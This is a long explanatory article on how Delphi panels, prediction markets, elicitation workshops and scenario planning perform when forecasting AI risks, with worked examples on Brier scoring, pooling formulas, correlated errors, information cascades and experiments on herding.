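# Do Delphi panels, prediction markets, scenario planning and elicitation workshops improve judgments of AI risk?

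## The methods and how their forecasts are scored

Delphi panels, prediction markets, structured elicitation workshops and scenario planning are four ways to get a judgment about the future from a group of people. Organisations use them when past records cannot answer the question, as with the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). An actuary can check a model of flood losses against flood records, but the AI catastrophes that most worry governments have not happened, and near misses have left few good records. Regulators still want estimates. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), companies that sign the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act commit to estimating systemic risks by "state of the art" methods, but experts do not agree on what those methods are.

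All four methods take more time and money than asking the same people separately and averaging their answers. Whether they produce better judgments than that average depends on the method, the kind of question, and what counts as better.

### What goes in and what comes out

A Delphi panel answers the same questionnaire two or more times without meeting. Panelists send in estimates, preferably with reasons. A facilitator returns an anonymous summary, the panelists revise their estimates, and the average of the last round becomes the panel's answer. According to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey invented the method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, for a military problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi with 272 experts on AI. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic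 outcome on current trajectories, according to the project's summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Traders bet real or play money and don't need to talk to each other, but they all see the price, which serves as the group's probability. In late 2025, traders on Manifold, a play-money site, put the probability that AI would cause an incident resulting in $1 billion of losses or 100 lost lives at 25% by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities instead of trading, a formula combines them, and each person gets a score once the outcome is known.

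In a structured elicitation workshop, each expert privately writes down an estimate, the group discusses the differences with a facilitator, and each expert privately estimates again before the organisers combine the results. Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, treat this "estimate-talk-estimate" procedure as closely related to Delphi, with conversation in place of written feedback. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses one version, the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), to estimate how much language models help people do harm.

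Scenario planning usually yields no numerical forecast. Participants build several detailed accounts of how the future could go, often over long meetings, and test their plans against each. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare this with defence planning, where officials prepare for a contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is. Some projects add probabilities afterwards. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), wrote three accounts of AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, no human freelancer can outperform AI. On average, the panel's experts gave the slow account a 28% probability and the rapid one 23%. In December 2030, a panel of experts will vote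 on which account came closest.

### Five kinds of question about AI risk

Some questions ask for **a capability by a date**. LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a median forecast of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Such a question has a definite answer, but the answer can depend on the rules for what counts as a solution. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (a person chosen for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), gave 2027 only 2%. He explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he did so because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution.

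Suppose an AI finds a proof during 2026 and mathematicians accept it at once. On Mayland's reading, the 2027 question would still settle, or "resolve", as "No", and the 2% forecast would score better than the experts' 10%. On a looser reading, which requires only a credible report of a solution by the Institute, it could resolve as "Yes". In such a case, the wording of the resolution rule affects the scores more than anything the panel believed about AI.

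**A harm of a stated size within a few years** is the kind of event the Manifold market covers. LEAP has a version with a longer horizon, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Probabilities for "a serious AI incident" from different sources aren't directly comparable, because the thresholds differ. Manifold's is $1 billion, with each death counted as $10 million. California's law SB 53 sets it at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion, while the Delphi with 272 experts reserved "catastrophic" for harms such as a million deaths or $100 billion.

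**A parameter in a risk model** is a narrower target. A risk model breaks the path from an AI system to a harm into pieces (how many people try, how often each step succeeds, how much damage follows) and assigns a number to each. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to estimate one such quantity, the share of novices who would complete three core laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus with help from language models (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 27%. In the randomised trial of 153 participants, 5.2% of the novices with language models completed the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. A risk modeller who used the median forecast would have entered a figure five times too high and learned of the mistake within months.

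In **a conditional forecast about a policy**, people estimate the probability of an event if some other event happens. For example, in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts imagined a world in which AI lets half of all non-experts synthesise influenza virus. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 1.25% in that world. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) and the law made sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen customers and orders. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts in this form, because an official can't learn from an unconditional forecast of 20% whether a given action would change the probability. The official needs the difference between the two conditional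 forecasts, but no outcome can directly confirm it, because only one of the two worlds can come about and the forecast for the other is never scored.

The last forecasts are about **extinction by 2100**. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked through it together. They estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group, all domain experts (people chosen for their knowledge of the subject), said 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, said 0.12%, which is lower by a factor of more than 160. These forecasts are hard to score because the sceptics can't be proved right before 2100 and no one would be alive to score the forecasts after an extinction.

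### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happened. For a quantity, such as the share of novices who finish a task, it can be measured as the gap between the estimate and the result. Probabilities are harder to score, because a forecast of 30% isn't proved wrong whether or not the event happens.

One check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events they put at 30% occur. Brier (1950) published an early calibration check of 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. When the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. But a well-calibrated forecast isn't always useful. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but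 doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

The Brier score covers both faults. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose someone gives three events 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first happens:

(0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

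The average is 0.18. Saying 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Brier's original formula also adds the squared gap for the event not happening, which doubles every score for a yes-or-no question. The scale then runs from 0 to 2, and the same three forecasts score 0.36. Both versions are in use, so readers have to check which one a paper uses before comparing its scores with those from other sources.

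Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards honesty, as Kolassa explains in *The Brier score and its decomposition*. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, the expected penalty with squared gaps is 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so the honest answer is best. With plain gaps, the expected penalties would be 0.42 for 70% and 0.30 for 100%, so exaggerating would give a better score.

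Kolassa also splits the score into a penalty for poor calibration, a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones, and a term for how uncertain the outcomes were, which doesn't depend on the forecaster. Statisticians call the credit "resolution", a different sense of the word from the settling of a question. In a worked example with 64 forecasts, the score is 0.199, which comes from adding the calibration penalty of 0.012, subtracting the credit of 0.061 and adding the uncertainty term, the largest of the three, at 0.249. A Brier score of 0.10 on easy questions may therefore reflect less skill than 0.20 on hard ones, so two methods are comparable only if they were used on the same questions.

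### Why the average is the thing to beat

The answer from a Delphi panel or workshop should also be compared with the average of the same people's separate answers. Beating a typical expert, as the group usually will, shows very little, because averaging alone removes a good deal of error. For example, if three experts estimate a quantity whose true value is 10 and say 4, 9 and 20, their errors are 6, 1 and 10, or 5.7 on average. The mean of their answers is 11, an error of only 1 without any discussion. If they then spend a day in a workshop and settle on 13, their error is 3, which is much smaller than their average individual error but larger than the error from averaging their original answers.

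The fair comparison is with the independent average, the mean or median of estimates that people made without contact, which older papers call a "statistical group". Rowe and Wright suggest that a Delphi's own first round may serve better than estimates from a separate set of people, because using the same panelists removes a large source of noise. They add that panelists who know others will see their answers may think harder in that first round than people who just fill in a form. A Delphi compared with its own first round could therefore look a little less useful than it is.

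### Rare events hardly show up in the score

Everything so far assumes that outcomes arrive and that they are informative. Neither holds for the gravest AI risks. Suppose that two groups forecast the same 100 independent events, one giving each event a 0.1% chance and the other 1%, and that none of the events happens. The probability of that result is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, if the lower figure is right, and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, if the higher figure is right. The result therefore favours the lower estimate by only about 2.5 to 1, and someone who began undecided between the two groups would end up about 71% confident in the lower one. Getting to odds of 20 to 1 would take about 330 events, none of which happened. For a risk that people estimate year by year, that is more than three centuries.

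Brier scores make the disagreement even harder to see. If none of the events happen, the group forecasting 1% averages 0.0001 and the group forecasting 0.1% averages 0.000001. A single 50% forecast on an ordinary question adds 0.25, as much as 2,500 of the 1% forecasts, so scores in a tournament that mixes common and rare events mostly reflect forecasts of the common ones.

Real forecasts of rare harms differ more than those in this example. When Parry and colleagues asked about a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. If 2028 passes without such an outbreak, as nearly all the forecasters expect, we will have almost no evidence of who was right. AI risks are also not independent, unlike the hundred imaginary events. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with valuable skills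 for writing malware probably has valuable skills for evading detection too. If a hundred harms share causes and none occurs, that may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent outcomes.

One way around this problem is to score people on related questions that do resolve and trust the best scorers on the rest. Parry and colleagues could try this because their forecasters had answered both kinds of question. The 15 who did best on the trial put the probability of the 2028 outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. The difference is small beside the 200-fold spread in forecasts, and it doesn't show whether skill at predicting a laboratory trial carries over to predicting epidemics. Jackson and colleagues describe the same problem for risk models, which nobody can validate without the outcomes the models are meant to help prevent.

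### Benefits other than better probabilities

These methods can also help a group without improving its probabilities. In the classical form of Delphi, panelists name the issues themselves in an open-ended first round, and they may raise a risk that the organisers had missed. Jackson and colleagues argue that building a risk model helps even before anyone adds numbers, because the work exposes assumptions, gaps in the evidence and the steps on which an attack depends. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk aimed to explore a disagreement, which such a project can do successfully even if neither side changes its probabilities.

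These benefits are real, but a Brier score does not measure them, so they need a separate comparison. A workshop that identifies 30 risks has helped only if the same people would have identified fewer by writing lists on their own.

People can easily mistake agreement among forecasters for accuracy. Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters how the trial had come out, showed them one another's forecasts, and asked about outbreaks again. The new answers fell into a notably narrower range. This may partly reflect learning from the trial, which was new evidence, and partly herding, in which people move towards other people's estimates without gaining any evidence. The survey cannot separate the two because the forecasters received both kinds of information together.

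## Why pooling helps and how shared errors undo it

In the earlier example, three experts said 4, 9 and 20 about a quantity whose true value was 10. Their average, 11, was as close as the best of the three, and nobody had to know beforehand which expert that would be. An identity in arithmetic explains the result:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

The experts' squared errors are 36, 1 and 100, which average 45.7. The variance, which is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean, is 44.7. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error leaves 1, the squared error of the experts' mean estimate of 11. Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the mean estimate is never larger than the experts' average squared error. The same holds for Brier scores, where lower is better. If three forecasters give 10%,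 30% and 80% to an event that then happens, their scores average 0.447, while their mean forecast of 40% scores 0.36. A panel's average beating its typical member is therefore weak evidence that the panel did well.

People often call this identity the diversity prediction theorem and cite it as proof that diverse groups are more accurate. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that this follows only when the groups being compared have the same average individual error. If a fourth expert joins the three and says 60, the variance rises from about 45 to 484, but the average moves from 11 to 23, much further from the truth.

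A harder test is whether the average beats a member whom the organisers pick for past skill. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) works out when it does, allowing for biased members and related errors. It concludes that a weighted average is almost always the better choice, unless the organisers can identify the best member with certainty.

### What related errors cost

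The identity describes one question after the answer has come in. Someone planning a panel needs to know what to expect beforehand. Suppose that each of n judges makes errors that centre on zero with variance s², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The sum of the errors then has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs², where the second term comes from the pairs of judges who err together. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

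s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

Averaging twenty judges cuts the variance to a twentieth of one judge's when their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), but only to 0.525 of it when r = 0.5, the same reduction as averaging 1.9 independent judges. In general, n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Adding another 80 judges with the same correlation would raise this effective number from 1.90 to 1.98, and no panel, however large, could exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) analyses this equivalence between many dependent sources and a few independent ones.

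In practice, r varies a good deal. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for the errors of human forecasters. Twenty people would then be equivalent to about seven independent forecasters at the low end of that range and three at the high end. INSEAD Knowledge cites an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts, but the correlation between their errors may be lower, because even excellent managers' forecasts would correlate when they all track the same sales.

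Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of selected models that forecast COVID-19 cases for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. At that level, pooling 28 equally good models helps only as much as pooling 1.6 independent ones. Correlated errors removed much of the gain from pooling, but not all of it. The agency's combined forecast of COVID-19 deaths, which drew on 28 models, was only 1% more accurate than the best single model, but nobody knew in advance which model that would be. The combined forecast had 34% less error than a naive baseline, compared with 13% less for the median model.

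This makes the choice of panelists matter more than their number. Take two judges whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.8. The error of their mean has a standard deviation of 9.5. Adding a third judge just like them lowers it to 9.3, while adding an outsider whose errors are 30% larger but uncorrelated with theirs lowers it to 7.7. Davis-Stober and colleagues find that the ideal addition would be someone whose errors run opposite to the group's. A less expert member with different sources may therefore improve an AI risk panel's average more than another researcher who reads the same papers and benchmark results as the rest.

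A bias that everyone shares is worse still, because averaging doesn't reduce it at all. If all the judges tend to be 5 units too high, and their remaining errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10, a single judge is typically off by about 11 units. The average of twenty judges is typically off by about 5.5, and the average of two thousand by about 5.0. The forecasts of the laboratory trial on virus reconstruction seem to share such a bias, since at least half of the 77 forecasters were too high by a factor of five or more. Asking another 77 people from the same pool would probably have produced much the same answer.

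Panelists who never meet can also share errors if they consult the same language models. Spiro asked three older models from different companies 568 settled questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro then looked for the influence of language models on human forecasts in 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Spiro found no detectable effect, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it covered forecasts made only a few months after the launch. The result is therefore weak evidence about panelists who now use such models every day.

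### Information cascades

Panel members who start with independent evidence can still waste it if they answer one after another. In 1992, Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch modelled this process, known as an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys these models and the theory that grew from them.

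Suppose a panel must answer a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely at the start. Each panelist has one private clue, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. They answer aloud in turn, and everyone hears the answers but not the clues.

Ann speaks first and follows her clue, so Bob can work out her clue from her answer. If his own clue agrees, he repeats her answer. If it conflicts, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we assume he follows his own clue. When Ann and Bob have both said yes, Carol therefore knows of two clues for yes, and she says yes even if her own clue points to no. Dan realises that Carol would have said yes whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position as she was, so he also says yes whatever his clue is, and so does everyone after him.

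Ann and Bob are both wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases, and the whole panel then follows them. In another 42% of cases they disagree, their clues cancel out, and Carol answers as if she were first. Counting those restarts, the panel ends up in a wrong cascade about 16% of the time. In the version that Bikhchandani and colleagues set out, people with evenly balanced evidence toss a coin, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises to about 25%, only slightly below the 30% chance of error for one person answering alone. If 21 people with clues of the same quality voted in secret, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

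Each person in this model makes the best use of what they know, but those who come later are worse off because they never learn what the others' clues were. The agreement is also fragile. A hundred people may give the same answer based on two clues, so one modest piece of public evidence can overturn it.

Bikhchandani and colleagues describe several things that weaken cascades. If people can see the clues as well as the answers, a large enough group eventually settles on the truth, which is a reason to circulate arguments and not just votes. It also helps to have people vote from most junior to most senior, so that juniors don't simply defer. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in this order, and some US Navy courts still do something similar.

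A finer answer scale usually helps as well. If Ann had to state a probability, she would say 70%. Bob would say 84% if his clue agreed and 50% if it didn't, so Carol could work out his clue from his answer. But a scale with only three steps can be worse than yes or no. Suppose panelists must rate a risk as 0, 0.5 or 1 and want to minimise their squared error. If each clue is right 70% of the time, Ann's best answer is 0.5 whichever way her clue points, so she reveals nothing, and everyone after her chooses 0.5 too. With five steps, the typical error of the final answer falls from 0.5 to under 0.2. This problem could also affect organisations that rate AI risks as low, medium or high if their raters can see one another's answers. Even a continuous scale doesn't prevent cascades in Banerjee's version, where only an exactly right answer is rewarded, so people copy one another exactly.

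Delphi panels and structured workshops begin with private estimates, so no cascade can form before the first answers are collected. People may still drift towards the group's figure in later rounds, and how far they drift has to be tested by experiment.

### What discussion can add

Averaging forecasts can also waste evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, so each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. The average, also 2/3, is correct if they saw the same flip. If they saw different flips, there have been two heads in two flips, and the correct answer is 3/4. The two forecasts alone aren't enough to determine which case applies, whatever the formula, but the experts could find out by asking each other which flip they saw.

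Discussion can therefore beat the independent average when people hold different pieces of evidence and mention them, but people who all hold the same evidence have nothing new to tell each other. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) makes this argument about teams of AI agents, saying that when agents read identical documents, deliberation can only reinforce the view they already share.

Discussion also catches misread questions. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, consider a question whose right probability is 30% on one reading and 80% on the other. If nobody can find out which reading the asker meant, and both are equally likely, the average of 55% is correct. If the asker is in the room, 55% is wrong on either reading, and the forecasters can quickly ask which was meant and answer 30% or 80%. The Millennium Prize question may be a real example.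 If some forecasters overlooked the Clay Institute's two-year wait and others allowed for it, an average of their forecasts would mix answers to two questions.

Both benefits come from exchanging reasons. Panelists who see only each other's numbers can infer that someone has relevant information, but they can't tell what it is or whether their own estimates already account for it.

### Pooling small probabilities

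Once the estimates are in, someone has to choose a formula, and for small probabilities the choice can change the answer several times over. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of some AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The mean is 7.3% and the median is 1%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. It turns each probability into odds (1% becomes 1 to 99), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and turns the result back into a probability, here 1.6%. The rules also react differently when one expert changes their mind:

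| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 30% | 7.3% | 1% | 1.6% |
| The lowest falls to 0.0001% | 7.3% | 1% | 0.4% |
| The highest rises to 60% | 13.3% | 1% | 2.0% |

The mean depends mostly on the most worried expert, who contributes 6 of the 7.3 points. Whether that is a fault depends on why the experts disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean when one expert has roughly the right model and nobody knows which. If each of the five is equally likely to be that expert, 7.3% is the right probability. The mean also ensures that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The mean gives each outcome a third, while the geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%,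 which adds up to less than 100%.

A reader's comment on the same essay gives the counterexample. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, and buying tickets looks worthwhile.

The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, which is right if the person giving the lower figure has good evidence for it. According to Tammet and colleagues, it is exact when two forecasters report the same evidence. When new evidence arrives that everyone interprets alike, updating each forecast and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. But a single answer of 0%, whether from an overconfident expert or a typing error, forces the pooled probability to zero regardless of the other forecasts.

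The median resists both kinds of outlier. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally did better than the mean in data from forecasting tournaments. But it doesn't reflect how far the dissenters are from the rest of the group. The expert at 30% may be confused, or may be the only one who has seen a worrying test result, and the median is 1% in both cases.

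For AI catastrophes, the disagreement often seems to be about which model of the world is right, which favours the mean. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% average to 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. The mean is the better summary for someone who thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right. Someone who thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right should use a weighted mean, which is about 2.1%. In either case, the result depends mostly on the weights, which come from a judgment about the two groups and not from a pooling formula.

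Scores also can't easily show which pooling formula is better, because forecasts of rare events hardly affect them. The choice of formula matters much more for decisions. A safeguard that costs 5% of the loss it would prevent is worth buying if the probability of that loss is 7.3%, but not if it is 1.6%. An organisation that publishes only a pooled figure has chosen the formula for its readers, so it should publish the separate estimates too.

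### Extremising

Extremising means pushing a pooled probability away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. In the coin example with two different flips, the average of 2/3 is odds of 2 to 1 and the correct answer of 3/4 is odds of 3 to 1, so the power needed is about 1.58, because 2 raised to that power is 3. The correction makes sense because each expert saw only half the evidence and was rightly cautious about the rest.

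How far to extremise a pooled forecast, or push it away from 50%, depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Tammet and colleagues simulated pairs of forecasters who started from 50%. When the two had independent evidence, the right correction was to raise the geometric mean of their odds to the power of 2. When they had seen the same evidence, the right power was 1, which means no extremising. When they shared one observation and each had one private observation, the best power was 1.2, but some error remained at every power because the right correction varied from case to case.

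Discussion and extremising are therefore partly substitutes. After a good discussion, each forecaster's estimate already reflects the others' evidence, so extremising would count that evidence twice. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that averages need little extremising when they come from close teams and a lot when they come from widely different sources. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the averages of superforecaster teams often need very little or none. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Crowd prediction systems* that extremising has a good record in prediction polls where forecasters work apart.

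That record is a poor guide to rare catastrophes, because 50% may be the wrong point to push away from. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a case in which the usual formula moves the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose an event has a 10% chance before anyone looks into it, and two experts with independent evidence both arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. Together, their evidence multiplies the odds by nine, to 1:1, so the right answer is 50%. The usual formula squares the pooled odds of 1:3 and gives 1:9, which is the original 10%.

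Extremising should therefore push the pooled estimate away from the probability that people would have given before seeing their evidence, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) argues that any pooling method should include this figure. Forecasters have no agreed figure for an AI catastrophe. Raising the odds behind the five experts' 1.6% to the power of 1.5 would cut the estimate to 0.2%, but if they had all started from 0.1% and moved up on separate evidence, the correction should raise it instead. Without a defensible starting point, organisers should leave such estimates unextremised.

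## Experiments on discussion and herding

Researchers study how discussion changes a group's estimates by collecting private answers, letting people learn something about each other's answers, and then asking again. The independent average comes from the first set of answers. Nearly all of these experiments use questions with known answers, such as the length of a border or the number of sweets in a jar. Their results seem to conflict, partly because some researchers report the error of the group's average and others report the error of its typical member.

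### Seeing other people's numbers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12. Each student sat alone at a computer and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime five times each, earning money for accurate answers. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's answers on two others, and nothing on the two control questions.

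When students could see each other's answers, their answers became much more similar, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true value ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers. The students were also more confident than on the control questions. A minister who consulted such a group after the fifth round would hear more agreement and more confidence, but the average answer would be hardly better than before.

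Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that the individual students had improved. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed but argued that the group could still suffer from "collective tunnel vision". Both points can hold. Suppose the three experts who said 4, 9 and 20 about a true value of 10 learn that their average is 11, and each moves halfway towards it, to 7.5, 10 and 15.5. Their average squared error falls from 45.7 to 12.2, but their average answer is still 11. The exchange greatly helps anyone who will act on their own estimate, but it doesn't help an organisation that was going to average the estimates anyway. It also makes the experts appear to disagree less than their separate evidence warrants.

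*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) reanalysed six experiments, including this one, with 2,236 trials in all. Answers moved closer together in 90% of the trials. After open discussion, people who revised their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in trials where the group's average got worse. An expert who says a workshop improved their estimate may therefore be right even if the workshop made the organisers' published figure less accurate.

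The same split between individuals and groups appears outside the laboratory. In 2020, Zhi Da and Xing Huang published a study of Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. Users who looked at more of the information on the site, including other people's forecasts, made better forecasts themselves. But they put less weight on their private knowledge, so less of it reached the consensus, which became less accurate. Because users chose how much to look at, Da and Huang also ran an experiment with the site that restricted this information for randomly selected stocks and users. The consensus was more accurate when people forecast independently, and Estimize then began routinely hiding earlier forecasts. For an organisation that pools forecasts, this is stronger evidence than a quiz about Swiss borders, because these forecasters were predicting real events. However, they did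 not discuss their reasons, so the study did not measure what a good conversation would have added.

Even the choice of which number to show people can change a panel's answers. In the Zurich experiment, a few enormous answers pulled the mean far above most of the rest. When asked how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006, students gave first answers with a mean of 838 and a median of 170. The true number was 198. Students who saw a mean like this tended to revise upwards, which happened to help a little because most answers had been too low.

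For small probabilities, the same pull could raise or lower the group's estimate. The five experts who put the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30% have a mean estimate of 7.3% and a median of 1%. If a facilitator shows them the mean and each moves halfway towards it, their median rises to 4.2%. If the facilitator shows them the median and each moves halfway towards that, their median stays at 1% but their mean falls to 4.2%. Both shifts happen without anyone learning anything about AI. Organisers can reduce the problem by showing experts the same kind of average that they intend to publish, or by showing all the estimates with the reasons for them.

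### Who has the most influence

If everyone moves towards the average by the same proportion, the average doesn't change. It changes only when some people have more influence than others, and whether it improves depends on who has more influence. Suppose the three experts settle on a weighted average that gives one of them 60% of the weight and the others 20% each. The group arrives at 10.2 if the expert who said 9 has the most weight, which is closer to the truth than the plain average of 11, but at 14.6 if it is the expert who said 20.

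Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran an experiment with 1,040 people in online networks of 40 and another 320 who worked alone. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the share of a crowd wearing hats, and earned more money for better answers. After answering, those in networks saw the average answer of the people they were connected to, and everyone could revise twice.

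In the decentralised networks, each person was connected to four others. The typical member's error fell by 23%, and the error of the group's mean fell by about a tenth, from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first answers. The group mean's error fell in 12 of the 13 networks but barely changed in the groups whose members worked alone. So seeing only other people's numbers can improve on the independent average, which had not happened reliably in Zurich.

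The group seems to have improved because participants whose first answers were accurate revised them less than participants who were further off, which gave the accurate answers more influence on the rest. This difference in revision remained after Becker and colleagues allowed for how far each person was from their neighbours. In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, a dissertation that includes a version of the study, Becker (2018) adds that the group's mean improved most on the tasks where the difference was strongest. Becker also argues from simulations that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a gain of this size.

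In the centralised networks, one randomly chosen person was connected to all 39 others, who saw only that person's answer. The group then moved towards the central person's answer. When that person's first answer pulled the group in the right direction, the error of the group's mean answer fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it pulled the group in the wrong direction, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. The central person pulled the group in the right direction on 30 of the 57 tasks, or about half.

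A workshop in which everybody defers to the chair or to a famous researcher has much the same structure. Putting a more accurate person at the centre would help, but Becker and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04 or less, on average) between a participant's accuracy on one kind of question and their accuracy on another. Forecasting skill may be more consistent than skill at counting sweets, as people who select superforecasters assume. Even so, an organiser would need to see someone's record on similar questions before giving them that much influence.

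Confidence affects influence in face-to-face discussion too. In 2021, Ike Silver, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock published two laboratory studies in which 211 teams held 969 discussions about quantities such as distances, historical dates and stock prices. Participants nearly always expected discussion to make their answers more accurate, but the results were mixed when compared with the average of their first answers. Discussion was more likely to help if the more accurate members of a team had been more confident beforehand. Silver and his colleagues call this match between confidence and accuracy "collective confidence calibration". It differs from calibration in forecasting because a team can have it even if every member is overconfident, as long as those who know least are the least sure.

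### Talking in small groups

The Zurich students and the people in Becker's networks could not explain their estimates to each other. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014), participants privately estimated quantities such as the percentage of American deaths due to heart attacks, and some of them then interacted. Later researchers report that discussion in an online chat room made estimates more accurate, and that the study confirmed Farrell's point that individuals' estimates improve.

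In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested discussion on a much larger scale, with an audience of 5,180 at an event in Buenos Aires. People had 20 seconds to answer each of eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Afterward, they answered all eight again on their own. The main comparisons use the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete answers.

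The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. Averages for the questions that nobody discussed improved by less than 3%, so a second chance to think does not explain this. Discussion seems to have reduced a bias that many people shared, which averaging cannot remove. When Navajas and colleagues repeated the procedure in a laboratory with 100 students, four groups again beat the whole original crowd.

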